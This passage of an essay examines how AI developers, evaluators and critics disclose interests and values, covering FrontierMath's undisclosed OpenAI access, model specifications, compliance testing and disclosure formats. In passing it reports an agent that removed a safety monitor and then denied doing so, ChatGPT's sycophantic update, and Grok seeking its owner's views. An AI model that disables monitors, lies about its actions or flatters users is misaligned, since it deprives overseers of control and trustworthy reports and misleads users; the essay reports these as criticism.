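Casper and colleagues argue that a policymaker who knew about the roles might have read the article very differently. She would have had good reason to examine it more closely, because a high standard of evidence suits companies that hope to avoid regulation. But the standard could still be right. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also makes a better argument against the standard, one that doesn't depend on who wrote the article. Developers hold much of the evidence about AI risks, so a government that waits for proof before requiring them to share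 anything may never get that proof.

Casper and his co-authors want governments to act sooner, and all three signed a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Their own commitments could explain why they looked for their opponents' company roles, but don't affect whether those roles existed, which anyone can check.

Abeba Birhane and others analyzed the values expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. They found that performance-related values appeared far more often than users' rights and ethical principles. A researcher who writes that her method is faster and more accurate is telling readers what she thinks matters, even though few people would call that a value disclosure.

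### FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, uses its FrontierMath test to assess whether models can solve difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The test measures ability rather than safety, but it is the best-documented case of late disclosure in AI evaluation.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot of the benchmark. Epoch then approached several funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing in January 2025. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

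The contract also barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI without the company's permission. Epoch asked for permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but announced it before getting an answer. The contract did allow Epoch to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was paying. Epoch told some of them, but many didn't know.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had scored below 2%, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025). The same day, with OpenAI's permission, Epoch announced the partnership and added an acknowledgement to its paper, but it still didn't reveal that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions.

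This came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained online that contributors had not been told. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch promised to let future contributors learn about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements without being asked.

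The December announcement disclosed OpenAI's funding but not its access to the solutions. The access mattered more because it gave OpenAI a way to raise o3's score, which the funding did not. A reader who knew only about the funding could still have assumed that the problems were new to OpenAI's models. Access would matter just as much in a safety test, because a developer that has the prompts can train its model to refuse exactly those prompts.

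If the mathematicians had known who was paying, they could have refused to take part, asked for more money or insisted on written limits on how OpenAI used their work. Telling them later could not restore those options. Research on disclosure is mostly about its effects on readers, but contributors also need disclosure, and they need it before they agree to take part.

The delay also damaged the credibility of a result that may have been sound. The AI critic Gary Marcus called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful", and said nobody should take the company seriously unless it explained how it had used the problems. Epoch could answer such doubts only by citing a verbal promise.

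Nobody has shown that the 25% was wrong or that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. An OpenAI researcher said publicly that the company hadn't used them to guide o3's development. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10%. The gap isn't evidence of cheating, because the released model was a different version, it probably had less computing time per problem, and the set of problems had changed.

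Epoch's 50 reserved problems offered a better check, because OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. A model that had learned the other solutions should do worse on these. But with only 50 problems, the check can detect only a large difference. If a model solves 25% of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, without any advantage from them, it should solve 12 or 13 of the reserved ones. Chance could easily reduce this to 8 or 9, and the gap becomes statistically significant only if the model solves about 6 or fewer. If access to the solutions raised a score from 20% to 25%, the difference would almost certainly go unnoticed.

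### Are safety warnings marketing?

In each of these cases, someone failed to disclose an interest. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, are widely known to profit from AI, and in 2026 people argued about what that implies.

The argument grew in September, as both companies prepared to go public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Trent (2026) replied in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic was using existential risk as marketing.

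In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander separates three versions of the claim that companies warn about AI out of self-interest. In the first, companies call AI dangerous so that customers will think it is powerful. In the second, they talk about extinction to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies use the danger to argue for rules that only a few large firms can meet.

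Even if one of these stories were true, it would show less than its supporters suggest. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a grave danger. If companies issue warnings 90% of the time when the danger is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, a warning should raise her estimate to 50%. If the profit motive makes them issue warnings 90% of the time in both cases, a warning should leave her estimate at 10%. She should lower it only if she thinks companies are more likely to warn when there is no danger. A company's interest can make its warnings worthless as evidence, but the reader then has to judge the danger from other evidence.

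Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this could have cost him $2 million in equity. People who give up money to warn about AI are harder to accuse of having a financial motive. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, isn't worried, and he runs a $3 billion AI company.

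This is good evidence against the idea that companies invented the fear. It is weaker evidence about the danger itself, because the researchers have read many of the same arguments and are giving opinions about something that hasn't happened. "No company affiliation" also refers only to the employer listed on a paper's title page, which can miss many other ties, as the social media study shows.

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies, so Amodei can't have made up his beliefs to sell Claude. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he feared a race in which companies neglected safety.

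He could hold these beliefs sincerely while his company profits from them. Industrial selection doesn't require anyone to lie, since investors could prefer founders whose honest beliefs happen to attract good staff and cautious customers. A warning from 2013 also doesn't explain why a company repeats it in a particular week of 2026. Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". His evidence supports this if the stories claim that the beliefs were made up, but it doesn't settle whether they are true as claims about timing, emphasis or the choice of policies.

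Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes this narrower argument. He thinks that Amodei is sincere and that AI companies are in a dangerous race. But he points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's sale of shares, and he argues that every proposal in Amodei's essay would benefit Anthropic. He also expects readers who already trust Amodei to see the essay as responsible leadership, and those who don't to see it as a sales pitch.

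If a proposal benefits Anthropic, that is a reason to examine it, but the same rule can also benefit the public. Karpf's strongest objection would apply whatever Amodei's motives were. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them and the government can impose heavy fines. He also expects badly paid evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the company they monitor.

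### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it, and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, staff and public support. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests, and they conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

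The signatories don't agree about AI risk. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. So the statement is poor evidence that the danger was made up for marketing. Its main charge is hypocrisy, and that charge is most serious if the warnings are true.

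Nate Soares, who signed it and runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues this way in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his pen name (So8res, 2026). He judges the company by its leaders' stated view that superintelligent machines might destroy humanity. He writes that people who believe this and build the technology anyway have a duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that make them race. He doesn't need to know whether they are sincere to argue that, if they are, they are failing by their own standards.

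Some signatories also have commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs another AI company. Verdon runs Extropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The statement lists their job titles but not what they own. A reader who dismisses Anthropic's warnings because Anthropic profits from them should, to be consistent, also discount criticism from people whose companies might gain if Anthropic lost customers. The many mathematicians and philosophers who signed are less open to suspicion of commercial rivalry, though winning a Fields Medal doesn't make someone an expert on a company's safety policy.

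Readers can check several of the charges without relying on the signatories. The Center for AI Safety says that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company should slow down or strengthen its safeguards. Anyone can check this by comparing the old text with the new one. Records of what Anthropic asked legislators to change could show whether it tried to weaken safety bills, but deciding whether the changes were bad for the public would take an argument about each bill.

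"Not a safe AI company" is harder to check, because it depends on how much risk people should accept and what they compare Anthropic with. In September, an Anthropic spokesperson had said in response to Coxon that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. That could be true even if the signatories are right, since the whole industry may be unsafe. To test the spokesperson's claim, outsiders would need comparable results from several companies, including the prompts and exact counts, which developers rarely publish.

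## What model specifications say about their makers' values and interests

The signatories of the statement against Anthropic accuse it of "safety branding". A model specification is an obvious place to look for branding because a developer writes it about its own product, but it can also contain real disclosures of different kinds. "The model should give honest medical information" is a value for the model to act on. "We care more about people's freedom to decide than about protecting them from mistakes" is a value of the people who wrote the rule, while "We don't want to be sued" is an interest of the company.

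A model's values can differ from its authors'. For example, a pacifist could sensibly write a rule that a chatbot should stay neutral about war. OpenAI aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It says that it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom, and that if models obeyed only the instructions OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be judging morality for everyone.

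| Kind of disclosure | Example from OpenAI | What outsiders need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Values for the model | Answer objectively unless the user asks for a particular viewpoint | Access to the model and enough test questions |
| Values of the people who chose them | Human autonomy and intellectual freedom | Those people's other writing and decisions |
| Interests of the company | Keeping its "license to operate" | Accounts, contracts and training records |

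### OpenAI's "license to operate"

OpenAI has acknowledged that it cares about its reputation since it published the first version of the Model Spec in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists three objectives for the company's models: to assist developers and users, benefit humanity, and "Reflect well on OpenAI". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credited the company with being candid about its motives.

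OpenAI later replaced this objective with the goal of maintaining its "license to operate", which it explained as protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. In March 2026 it listed this goal alongside two others, releasing models that empower people and preventing serious harm. It said the goals were not direct instructions to the model but should help resolve ambiguities in the Spec. The company's interest can therefore affect the model's behaviour where the Spec is ambiguous.

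Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller she can take after drinking wine, and an OpenAI model tells her only to see a doctor. OpenAI might want that answer to protect her or to avoid a lawsuit. A reader who knows about both goals can see that the company has a reason to prefer vague answers even when they don't help the user, but can't tell how often that reason determines the model's answers.

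OpenAI also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. Someone at OpenAI has to decide which time does the user good, which is not always obvious. A student who studies for another hour and a lonely person who chats for another hour both raise the same usage figures. The stated intention concerns the model's responses, and the company says the Spec doesn't describe the whole product, so a notification designed to bring people back to ChatGPT could be consistent with that intention.

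OpenAI also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. OpenAI's promise doesn't cover chatbots that other companies build on the same model.

### Departments without names

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and a group from many departments approves the final text. Lawyers and communications staff are among those who give input.

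Their involvement reveals a little about the company's interests, because their jobs require them to consider its legal position and reputation. It reveals much less about values. OpenAI's account names departments but not people, so readers can't look up what the contributors believe or own. They also can't tell which department wanted a rule and which opposed it.

OpenAI reports that staff can often reach real consensus once they write down the trade-offs precisely. This may produce better rules, but outsiders would learn more from the disagreements. For example, if the lawyers had wanted a stricter rule on medical questions and the researchers a looser one, readers who knew this could see what the company had weighed. Agreement among colleagues who share an employer is also weak evidence that the public would agree. OpenAI partly addresses this by collecting public criticism and running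 projects to gather what it calls democratic inputs, and it says many changes to the Spec came from public feedback.

### The five values of October 2026

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is the eighth. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares its structure with the August version's. The new version replaces headings such as "Seek the truth together" and "Do the best work" with five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care.

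These are all values for the model. The explanation of who controls what describes the company's own role. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by OpenAI and developers.

Myrdal would have found the headings too vague to reason from. OpenAI had set itself a similar standard in March, writing that the Spec should "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that few people would disagree with the five values, but that they often conflict, so the Spec is about trade-offs. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have easy answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in hard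 cases.

One of the new examples is more useful. A user who once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI counts it as a violation if the model simply goes ahead or flatly refuses. The model should ask whether she means to make an exception. The example shows that OpenAI wants the model to remember her earlier wish but leave the decision to her, which readers couldn't have worked out from "facilitate human agency".

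OpenAI also removed sections telling the model to "love humanity" and "be curious", and described this as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. The label is evidence of the values of the people who chose it, since someone who considered love of humanity a basic value would be very unlikely to group it with advice on formatting.

The disclosures about OpenAI itself seem to have changed less. Mowshowitz found the red-line principles unchanged, and in March these included the promise about system messages. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI still promises to let users of its own products know the important rules behind the model's behaviour and the reasons for them. Its comparison mentions no change to the "license to operate" goal or the revenue promise, but it focuses on headings and new principles, so this is only weak evidence that both remain word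 for word.

Some of the changes serve both the public and the company. A new principle requires GPT, as the Spec now calls the model, to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct or shut it down, even if it is confident they are wrong. Many safety researchers want this, and so would any business that sells the model. Mowshowitz also notices that OpenAI's description of its highest-level rules now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law. A model that obeys the law protects other people, and it also protects OpenAI from lawsuits. Readers can't tell from the rule which reason mattered more.

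### Claude's constitution

Anthropic names the lead authors of its constitution for Claude, so readers can look into the people who chose the values. Before joining the company, one of them, Joe Carlsmith, published long essays on ethics and on the risk that AI systems will seek power. He has also explained publicly why he accepted Anthropic equity. A reader who thinks the constitution gives too much weight to distant catastrophes can check whether a named author has argued for that elsewhere, but can't do the same for contributors identified only as "colleagues from legal".

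Anthropic and OpenAI also treat their commercial interests differently. OpenAI lists its license to operate as a goal separate from preventing harm, so readers can see how the two might conflict. Anthropic instead ties commercial success to its mission. This is candid, but it makes the interest harder to correct for, because if making money serves the mission, the company can defend almost any profitable choice as moral.

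The warning against over-caution in model specifications could reflect either their makers' values or their commercial interests. Users benefit from a model that answers their questions, but a model that refuses less is also easier to sell. Rules that cost a company money are better evidence of its values, because a company that cared only about profit would have less reason to adopt them.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. Rules are easier to check. If a developer forbids its model to tell white lies, a single conversation can show a breach, whereas people can disagree about whether an answer was wise. But an author who describes good character has to explain what she admires and why, which may reveal more of her own values.

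The intended readers differ too. OpenAI writes its specification mainly for people, including its own staff. Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution, so an insincere passage could change how its product behaves. This gives the authors a reason to mean what they write. They may also have a reason to leave out things they would tell the public but not the model.

### Google, xAI and Microsoft

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app list kinds of output the app should avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. They are mostly product rules and reveal little about who weighed one value against another. Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

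xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing the system prompts of its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Grok had been raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Publication was a sensible response, since outsiders could then look for such a change themselves.

Grok's published prompt didn't reveal everything that shaped its answers. In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects, although the prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI explained that the model had identified the company as its maker and searched for the company's view to align its answers with it. xAI then changed the prompt. Musk's values had affected Grok's answers without anyone writing them down as a rule, and a specification can only disclose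 the values its writers know they are giving the model.

### Telling a fault from a choice

The best argument for publishing a specification is that it helps people tell whether a surprising answer is, in OpenAI's words, "a bug or a feature". In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, so critics could say the company had failed by its own standard. Without a published rule, they would first have had to argue about whether OpenAI had wanted a more flattering product.

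OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version as meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. A user whose harmless request is refused can report a fault if none of those reasons applies, or dispute the reason that does. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the public Spec doesn't contain every detail of the company's policies, though it says the text is fully consistent with the behaviour it intends. An odd refusal could come from an unpublished detail.

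Publication also makes changes visible. OpenAI keeps earlier versions online with a log of changes, and it has put the text in the public domain, so anyone can copy and compare it. Within five days of the October revision, Mowshowitz had used a comparison of the two texts to point out that a rule on controlling side effects had lost its top rank, so users could now explicitly override it. He regretted the change, though he reported an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no practical difference.

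Company summaries are less reliable for this purpose. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced the August revision in a short paragraph that describes new guidance on teenagers and false premises and mentions "a few other small changes". A reader who wants to know whether any of those changes favours the company has to compare the texts. The comparison often won't show why a rule changed, since a company can drop a rule because it was badly written or because it was expensive to follow.

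### Promises about motives

A company can publish values that it doesn't act on. Publishing them is easy, and attractive values may bring in customers, staff and goodwill from regulators, so a claim such as "We optimise for your benefit" would be good advertising even if it were false.

The revenue promise is especially hard to verify. OpenAI itself describes it as one of the commitments that go beyond directly measurable behaviour to the company's intentions in training. A model might give long, friendly answers because people learn more from them or because such answers keep people in the conversation longer. Testers would see the same answers in both cases, so to identify the reason they would need to know what OpenAI rewarded during training and what its staff said when they chose those rewards.

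The flattery by OpenAI's model in April 2025 shows how hard such questions are to answer. OpenAI said one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company could collect those ratings only to learn what helps people, but people may also approve of flattery that doesn't help them. The model can then learn to please its users without anyone deciding to put revenue first.

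A public promise can still affect conduct, because it raises the cost of being caught. Suppose that quietly training a chatbot to keep people online would earn its developer $200 million, which it would keep even if the story came out. If exposure would cost $300 million in lost customers and fines, the plan is profitable on average unless the chance of exposure is above 67%. If the company has publicly promised not to do this, exposure might cost $1 billion, and the plan loses money on average once the chance exceeds 20%. The promise is therefore worth something if employees or regulators might find out, but very little if the chance of exposure is 5%.

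### Compliance tests

OpenAI partly answers this objection by testing its models against the Spec. In March 2026 it released a small set of scenarios designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Its staff describe the set in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI charts compliance with each section of the Spec and reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones.

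The company adds that a small part of this improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. Suppose the Spec has 100 rules, 10 of which OpenAI wrote after training the older model. That model follows 80 of the 90 earlier rules and 2 of the 10 recent ones, so it scores 82%. A newer model follows 85 of the earlier rules and 9 of the recent ones, so it scores 94%. Of the 12 points of improvement, 7 come from the recent rules. OpenAI believes that the real effect is small and that most of the improvement is genuine.

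Covering many rules with few examples makes it easier to find the rules a model often breaks, but rare failures will usually slip through. If a model breaks a rule in 1 of every 200 relevant conversations, five test questions have only a 2.5% chance of revealing it:

1 − 0.995^5 ≈ 0.025

Testers would need about 598 questions on that one rule to have a 95% chance of seeing a breach. A popular chatbot might meet the same situation millions of times. OpenAI says it also runs more targeted tests of safety, truthfulness, sycophancy and other behaviour. After the April 2025 episode, it admitted that its pre-release tests had included none specifically for sycophancy, although the rule was already in the Spec.

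An average can also hide the failures that matter most. According to Constantin, OpenAI reported an incident a week before the October revision in which an agent removed a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. A compliance score could give that incident no more weight than a badly handled question about a recipe. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, which counts in its favour, and it doesn't claim that its models fully follow the Spec. It says that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can't cover every situation. It also says that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

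In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI argues that developers should describe how they make their models follow a specification and report how well this works. The description matters because compliance scores alone can mislead. A developer can raise them by weakening the rules, which is easier than improving the model. Compliance tests also don't measure whether the rules are good. They help readers check the values the developer gave the model, but not the developer's revenue promise or its staff's beliefs.

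### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The United States government has made disclosure part of its terms for buying language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

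The order told the White House budget office to write guidance and to let companies meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Agencies were to avoid, where feasible, demanding more sensitive material such as the model's numerical weights. Under the guidance, issued in December 2025, agencies ask for at least an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, user instructions and a way for users to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests.

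OpenAI's default fits these terms well because its models should approach questions objectively but may take a side when a user explicitly asks. An official can read that default in the published specification before buying, but she would have to test the model to learn whether it behaves that way.

Making disclosure a condition of sale also gives companies a financial interest in how they describe their values. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, so a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to remove language about them from its specification. It might retrain the model to match or only edit the document. An agency that reads the document without testing the model can't tell which the developer did, and if only the document changed, other readers lose information about what the model does.

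Agencies can end a contract with a company that breaks its terms and charge the company for the cost of removing its model. These penalties make false statements riskier, but also precise ones, because officials can more easily tell when a company has broken a precise promise than a vague one. A cautious lawyer might prefer "we aim to be fair" to a list of disputed questions and the answers the model should give.

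Who decides what is neutral also matters. Schroeder might sympathize with an elected government setting the standard for models it buys with public money. But the government chose which views to call dogma, and a later one could choose differently. If a company publishes its specification and keeps earlier versions online, voters can see how it responded to that choice.

### Telling users what a model values

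Experiments suggest that people trust a system more when someone tells them that it means well. In 2023 Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot, after telling some that it was caring, others that it was manipulative, and the rest that it had no motives. The description did not depend on which system people used, but participants told that the chatbot was caring found it more trustworthy and empathetic.

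Critics of value statements should worry about this result, because the extra trust had no basis in how the system worked. After the conversation, 88% of participants who had read that the chatbot was caring believed it, compared with 44% of those who had read that it was manipulative. If the same holds for commercial chatbots, a developer's praise of its own model may be more persuasive than a critic's warning. But the participants read only a bare statement of motive. A specification that admits to trade-offs and to an interest in avoiding lawsuits might make people more careful.

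The particular value matters as well. In 2021 Siddharth Mehrotra and colleagues asked 89 people to work on a hostage rescue scenario with five simulated agents, designed to share each participant's values to different degrees. People placed more trust in the agents whose values they thought were closer to their own. A real specification has to serve users who disagree, so a precise statement of values would probably win some of them over and put others off, as Dr Lohr's veganism did. That gives a company a commercial reason to prefer headings like "act with care", which few people would object to but which tell readers very little.

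## What form a disclosure should take

Researchers' disclosures can be vague. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers on technology whose authors named a company as a funder but declared no competing interests. Readers of such a paper know who paid, but not how much, when, or whether the company could have stopped publication. More detailed disclosures can include this information.

| Form | What a reader can do with it | Main weakness |
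|---|---|---|
| One-line funding statement | Read the methods more carefully | Gives no amount, dates or powers |
| Structured statement of interests | Judge what the funder stood to gain and could have changed | Long, and hard to check |
| Positionality statement | Guess which choices the authors' commitments affected | Rarely links a commitment to a choice |
| Conditional conclusion | Apply the result using her own values | Handles only one or two value choices |
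| Sensitivity table | See which choices change the verdict | The author picks the range of values |
| Public register | Look for ties the authors left out | Misses ties that nobody has to report |

### What the funder could do

A structured statement gives the amount of money, the dates and the funder's powers. Readers need the recipient's income to judge the amount. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many organisations that assess AI are small, so they can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. A $200,000 fee is 5% of annual income for an evaluator that takes in $4 million a year, but 50% for one that takes in $400,000. Dates matter because a job offer during an evaluation is more worrying than a grant that ended five years earlier.

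A funder's powers can matter more than its money, as they did when OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath solutions. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration in which Meta had to approve every experimental design, which the project's independent observer called "independence by permission". They also want reviewers to ask whether company scientists had a "first look" at the results, because a company that has seen them can quietly change or drop a project. A structured form should therefore record who approved the design, who saw the results first, and who could delay, edit or stop publication.

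*IBIB* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for businesses, has an unusually precise disclosure. The authors work for Iterate.ai, which sells such systems, and several of the eleven systems they rank belong to its competitors. They state that they tested no Iterate product, that Iterate paid the full $245.99 it cost to run the models, and that no vendor gave them credits, discounts or early access. This lets readers rule out favours from vendors, but low scores for rivals could still help Iterate's sales. Even a disclosure this precise doesn't let readers check the rankings, because the authors keep their test material private. They disclose this too, since outsiders can't prove them wrong without that material.

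### Conclusions for readers who disagree

Positionality statements have a drawback that their critics don't raise, which is that readers can't use "we care about future generations" in a calculation. A conditional conclusion gives readers something they can calculate with, and it doesn't require the author to describe herself.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 4% chance that a model is unsafe. As in the earlier release decision, the verdict depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Waiting becomes the better choice when that ratio exceeds 0.96 / 0.04 = 24, so she can write, "Release this model if you think releasing an unsafe model is less than 24 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Otherwise, wait." A reader who puts the ratio at 10 and one who puts it at 100 will disagree about the release, but both can use her report without knowing her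 own ratio.

Readers do need to know how uncertain the 4% estimate is, because the researcher's values may have affected it. If the chance were 2%, the tipping point would be 49, and if it were 8%, about 11.5. A reader who puts the ratio at 10 would release the model in all three cases, so he can ignore the dispute about the probability. A reader who puts it at 30 would release the model only if the chance were 2%, so his decision depends on which estimate is right.

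The same approach suits less dramatic decisions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of AI that sorts job applicants. One employer may care most about not missing strong candidates, and another about filtering out weak ones. An evaluator who reports how often each system rejects strong candidates and accepts weak ones, and says which system suits which employer, doesn't have to decide for them which error matters more.

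### Tables of verdicts

When several choices affect a verdict, a sensitivity table can show which of them matter. Larch, an invented AI company, tests its new model on 2,000 prompts, with one answer to each. Its scorers rate 6 answers harmful and 9 borderline. Larch had decided to release the model if fewer than 0.5% of answers were harmful, so it announces that the model is safe.

The 6 harmful answers give a rate of 0.30%, with a 95% interval that reaches up to 0.65% if the prompts are independent. Including the borderline answers raises the rate to 0.75% and the upper limit to 1.23%.

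| Highest acceptable rate of harm | Harmful only, best estimate | Harmful only, top of interval | Borderline included, best estimate | Borderline included, top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 0.5% (Larch's limit) | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 0.2% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

At Larch's own limit, the model passes only if borderline answers don't count and the best estimate is good enough.

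Larch could still mislead readers if its table showed only limits of 2%, 3% and 5%, all of which the model would pass. It should print the four rates themselves so that readers can apply their own limits. It should also leave out choices that never change the verdict, because a table covering all ten of Schroeder's choices, with two options each, would have 1,024 cells.

Engineers in older fields often start from an explicit limit on risk. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes standards that express acceptable risk as a target probability of dangerous failure. AI developers mostly use levels of capability instead, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), and many count only the risk that a model adds to some baseline. These baselines differ. A model that adds little risk compared with a rival's chatbot might add a lot compared with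 a library, so the table should list the baseline as one of the choices.

The table is also relevant to who chooses the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that such limits express how much risk a society will accept, but that AI laboratories and safety organisations have taken over setting them. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that developers also choose which kinds of risk to consider and judge whether their own safeguards are good enough. A sensitivity table lets outsiders see whether their own limit would have stopped the release, but it gives them no say in the decision and doesn't cover risks that Larch never tested for.

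### Registers kept by someone else

Authors write their own disclosure statements, so readers can't easily tell what is missing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people on Meta's research blog who had received its grants or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. These counts don't show how often authors omit funding, since one grant may lead to five papers and another to none. With a public register, readers could look up a particular paper's author.

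Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that several journals share databases of conflicts of interest, partly to protect authors from honest mistakes. In a related step, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that creates a registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. Auditors must register by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). According to a summary of the bill that CalMatters published before he signed it, auditors must give the company a signed and dated statement that the audit followed the law, and they may not seek or accept a job there while they work on the audit. The bill also bars them from doing the audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

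Readers would learn more about auditors' interests if the state published each auditor's clients and fees along with the auditor's name. A register of researchers' interests would need developers to report the grants, paid travel and free use of models they give researchers. Reports like these made American drug companies' payments to doctors public. The register would still leave out researchers' friendships and beliefs.

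### The Epistemic Code

Navaie's Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment, a proposed set of rules for safety research, would require several of these disclosures. Its eight principles cover transparency, full reporting, matching claims to evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, red-teaming, uncertainty, and relevance to decisions. Reviewers score a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. They may use only the paper and the material it links to, and when in doubt they give the lower score.

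The rule on interests is part of the principle on full reporting.

| Score | What the paper discloses |
|---|---|
| 0 | No funding or conflicts of interest, and nothing about unequal access |
| 1 | Basic funding or conflicts, but not privileged access that affects whether others could repeat the work |
| 2 | All funding and relevant conflicts, and any access that an independent team would not have |

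Journals' disclosure forms often leave out unequal access, which is a good reason to adopt this rule. Epoch AI's first acknowledgement of OpenAI's support for FrontierMath would have scored 1 because it didn't mention OpenAI's access.

The rule doesn't require authors to disclose their values. The nearest requirement is in the principle on relevance to decisions. To score a 2, authors have to state what their claims do and don't imply and tell decision-makers how to use those claims. A conditional conclusion would be a good way to do this.

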